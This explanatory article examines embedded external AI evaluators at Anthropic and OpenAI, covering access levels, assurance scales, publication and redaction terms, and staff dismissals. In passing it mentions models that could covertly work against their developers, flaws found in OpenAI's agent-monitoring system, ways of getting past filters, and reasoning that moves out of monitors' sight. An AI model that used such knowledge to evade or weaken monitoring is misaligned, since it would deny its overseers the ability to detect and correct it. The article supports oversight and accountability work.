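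An assessor with full access to a model still can't see mistakes made by the company's staff. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a cyber test continue after a monitoring tool had flagged it, and an assessor could have learned this only from records or the staff. Records also show how a company arrived at its results. If it ran a safety test ten times and published only the best run, the log should contain the other nine. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators inside a company can also watch models develop during training and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

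More access can also correct false alarms. An assessor with four days might report that a model wrote a working attack program, but with four weeks could run the program and find that it crashes. Charnock and colleagues therefore count time as part of access, along with information about the model. Assessors often get little time. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

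Greater access carries risks for the company. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out details of a model's architecture from its word probabilities, and that anyone who has studied a filter closely knows how to get past it. An assessor who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Companies can let assessors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the model itself, record what they do, and keep sensitive documents in a room on site. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably make the risks manageable. However, the measures are better at preventing assessors from copying material than from using what they remember, and they take up the time of staff who may already be busy.

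The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information matches what the Code calls best practice, grey-box access matches the state of the art, and white-box access matches its "more innovative" processes. On this reading, evaluators could assess a small update to an existing model through queries alone, but would need more access for a model with much greater abilities than earlier ones.

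### The four assurance levels

Access limits how confident an auditor can be, and Brundage and colleagues turned this idea into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access to information | Methods and scope | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides | Mainly examines the properties of one system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
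| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | Assesses risks across the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | Covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | As AAL-3, with the evidence itself also under scrutiny | Not yet feasible |

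How long an audit should take depends partly on how fast its subject changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth assessments of matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and an extra review after a major release or serious incident. They recommend continuous automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight.

The top level is difficult because an auditor has to find out what a company has not disclosed. If a company gives her a list of 12 models, she can test them all and still not know whether there is a thirteenth. If she could also see how much computing power the company used, and the 12 models accounted for only 80 per cent of it, she would know to ask about the rest. But the company could falsify its computing records too, so she would need a way to check them.

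### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows this information to outsiders, who publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

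The six-person team has company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may tell them anything they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds architecture details because assessors may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six also keep their work from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

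METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

Other assessors have weaker rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers:

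- **First tier:** the assessor investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- **Second tier:** the assessor gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can publicly challenge.
- **Third tier:** the assessor has similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only one so far.

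Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and greater freedom to publish after the current review. Accenture's position is less clear, because the September announcement described employee-like access, but in October Anthropic said its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Companies may therefore use "embedded evaluators" to mean quite different levels of access and freedom to publish.

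### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's terms for assessors have changed quickly. When METR published its results on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August for a trial of deeper access. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some of the technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, and wrote a 61-page report for the company. The public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and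 Redwood have not verified this.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

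Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Its work therefore seems closer to specialist advice than to an audit or a fourth independent opinion on whether OpenAI is safe.

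The terms for METR at Anthropic differ noticeably from those that Apollo and Transluce have at OpenAI:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team or duration** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
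| **What the company can redact** | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| **What the assessor can say about redactions** | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
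| **Further limits on publication** | None announced | Restrictions on what employees say in conversation | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

"Other non-public information" covers nearly everything Transluce will see. The limit on internal models matters too, because several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models in internal tests. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but if it finds a serious problem there, the public won't hear about it from Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will learn of the problem.

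Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Its protocols for the programme cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

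Apollo's rule on conversations with OpenAI employees is the most unusual. If an engineer mentions over lunch that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently, for example from the monitoring records, or if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement (an *attestation*). If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes Apollo's terms.

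The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer may have misremembered the story or heard it from someone else. But it gives OpenAI some control over the facts that are hardest for an outsider to document. OpenAI does have a reason to cooperate, because a long list of declined attestations would make it look bad.

### The October dismissals

Before OpenAI signed these agreements, a dispute broke out over how its staff should deal with assessors. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson said this was for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety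 gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, gives both accounts.

According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. If the researchers told assessors something that company policy classed as sensitive, OpenAI could truthfully say it dismissed them for breaking the policy, and they could truthfully say it was for talking to assessors. The public evidence doesn't show what they shared or whether the assessors were entitled to it.

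The effect of the three dismissals on other employees may matter more than who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. This is a second-hand report from someone in a dispute with the company, but the dismissals are unlikely to have made staff more willing to talk. Clear written rules would help. Anthropic employees who talk to METR have to leave out three kinds of information, whereas OpenAI employees have to know whether they are on a list before they talk to Apollo.

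### OpenAI's promise of employee-like access

In September, Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Critics said in November that the agreements fall well short of this. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

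Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has given each assessor different terms and can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, or because sharing it is technically infeasible. The magazine isn't neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but much of its case comes from the assessors' own announcements. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

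OpenAI responded that no standard for embedded evaluations exists yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

There is no standard specifically for assessors inside a company, as Anthropic also said in September. Transluce will document its conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which is not specific to such assessors. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI could have adopted these terms.

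The lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI gave less access than Altman promised, however. "Employee-like" is a fairly clear description, and Anthropic had given METR that kind of access a month earlier. Transluce says its access is not comparable, so the critics are right about the first phase. OpenAI's promise of deeper access is easier to check than most because OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027. Thezvi, who also thinks OpenAI has broken its promise, reports that this assessment should last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

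Thezvi points out that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, whose third layer is an outside assessment of the company's controls. Apollo's work on whether safeguards would detect subversion fits that description, but it doesn't show whether staff act on an alert, which OpenAI failed to do in June.

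### Whether six people are enough

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs criticises Anthropic's arrangement, arguing that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says the six will get as much paperwork as employees do and will spend most of their time keeping up with it. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped other developers would copy it.

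Six people can't read everything, as Krell says, but they can read a random sample. Suppose the company has 10,000 records of monitoring alerts, and the team spends a few days reading 300 of them, chosen at random. If staff handled all 300 properly, then by the rule of three they probably mishandled at most about 1 per cent of the rest.

Sampling works badly when a problem is rare and serious. If only three of the 10,000 records concern an alert that someone deliberately hid, a random sample of 300 has about a 9 per cent chance of including any of them. An employee who knows about the alert could point the team to the right record in a minute. Free conversation with staff is especially valuable to a small team, so Anthropic's more open rules should partly make up for the team's size. OpenAI's assessors have narrower subjects, which are easier to cover, but they are less likely to hear about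 a problem that nobody thought to include.

METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its work openly in its report. If it reports no problems, that is reassuring only about the areas it lists as examined.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators place resident examiners inside it to notice dangerous ones before they harm the public. The company admits the comparison is imperfect.

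The biggest difference is that a bank examiner has more power than METR. She works for a regulator that can fine the bank or order it to change its practices, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss her. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If it finds that a safeguard doesn't work, it can say so, but it can't make Anthropic repair it. Krell adds that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

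METR can publish its findings, an advantage over bank examiners, who normally keep their reports confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's review, and its depositors knew nothing about them. An assessor without legal powers, such as METR, depends on customers, investors and politicians to put pressure on the company, so it needs publication rights more than a bank examiner does.

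Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them, which a bank can't do. NDTV reports that experts have called this a threat to independence. Anthropic addresses it with conditions that evaluators must meet, including expertise, no equity in the company and no financial dependence on it. These limit the choice, but the company still decides who qualifies. Public terms help more, because if Anthropic ended METR's access after a harsh report, people could judge that decision knowing which assessor had lost access and what it had written.

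### Why companies keep some findings secret

Some secrecy protects the public. If Transluce discovered that OpenAI's filters miss requests in a certain dialect, publishing the dialect would help attackers until OpenAI repaired the filters. Software companies and security researchers usually agree on a delay, often 90 days, after which the researcher publishes the flaw even if the company hasn't fixed it. OpenAI's protocols also provide for responsible disclosure periods. A fixed delay is better than an open-ended one because a company that can postpone publication until it finishes the repair has little reason to hurry.

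Withholding customer data and legal advice is also easy to justify, because an assessor rarely has to publish them to support a conclusion. Trade secrets are harder because, as a source told Reuters, disputes arise when information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property is also relevant to a model's risks. For example, many safeguards rely on monitors that check a model's written reasoning. If a company changed the model's architecture so that it reasoned more internally and wrote less down, the details would interest competitors, but the public would also have good reason to know that the monitors had less reasoning to check.

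An assessor can sometimes publish a finding without revealing the confidential information behind it. For example, she could write that a recent change has made monitoring less reliable, and by how much, without explaining the change. She can do this only if the company has told her about the change, so limits on what assessors see are more serious than limits on what they publish. An assessor who has seen confidential information can at least allow for it in her conclusions.

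The companies also worry about leaks of trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that this worry had led Anthropic and OpenAI to seek significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. The worry is reasonable for both of them, since METR now works inside two competing companies. But such control would also let a company remove findings that were merely embarrassing. Apollo's terms forbid this, though it is harder to prevent in practice because an embarrassing passage about an unreleased model will usually contain something confidential too.

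### What a redacted report can still establish

Redactions do the most damage when readers can't tell they were made. Suppose assessors write 100 reports, 30 of which contain a serious finding, and companies delete the finding from half of those 30. If the deletions leave no trace, 85 reports look clean, but 15 of them, or about 18 per cent, had a serious finding deleted. If every deletion leaves a mark, readers can trust the 70 unmarked clean reports and ask about the other 15. The summer trial at OpenAI worked in the first way, because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The newer agreements are closer to marking every deletion.

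Readers can't tell from a redaction mark alone whether the missing passage matters, but an assessor who has read it can help. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR could draw on an earlier version of the report containing five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, and it had also asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate wherever non-public evidence informed its conclusions, so readers can separate the claims they could check themselves from those they have to take on METR's word.

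Some findings remain useful after redaction. "We got past this safeguard in two days" is informative even without the method, and the company can confirm it privately. Readers can also learn a lot from a list of what the assessor asked for and didn't get. Reassuring conclusions lose more of their value when redacted. If an assessor writes that the risk is low but can't give her reasons, outsiders can't check her reasoning for mistakes, and they can't trust the conclusion more than they trust her.

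A second assessor could repeat the work under the same secrecy rules. If two teams with no contact reached the same conclusion from the same unpublished evidence, the public would have more reason to believe it. But no two of OpenAI's assessors have the same assignment, and Anthropic has only one assessor in its top tier.

The work that OpenAI announced in November is too recent to settle any of this. Transluce's staff were not due to start until early December, and Apollo's two reports will follow a four-month stay. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report on how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up its model development, which has already caused concern in the field. When the first full reports from inside the companies appear, readers could start with the sections on access and redactions, where assessors will have few complaints if the company has kept its promises.
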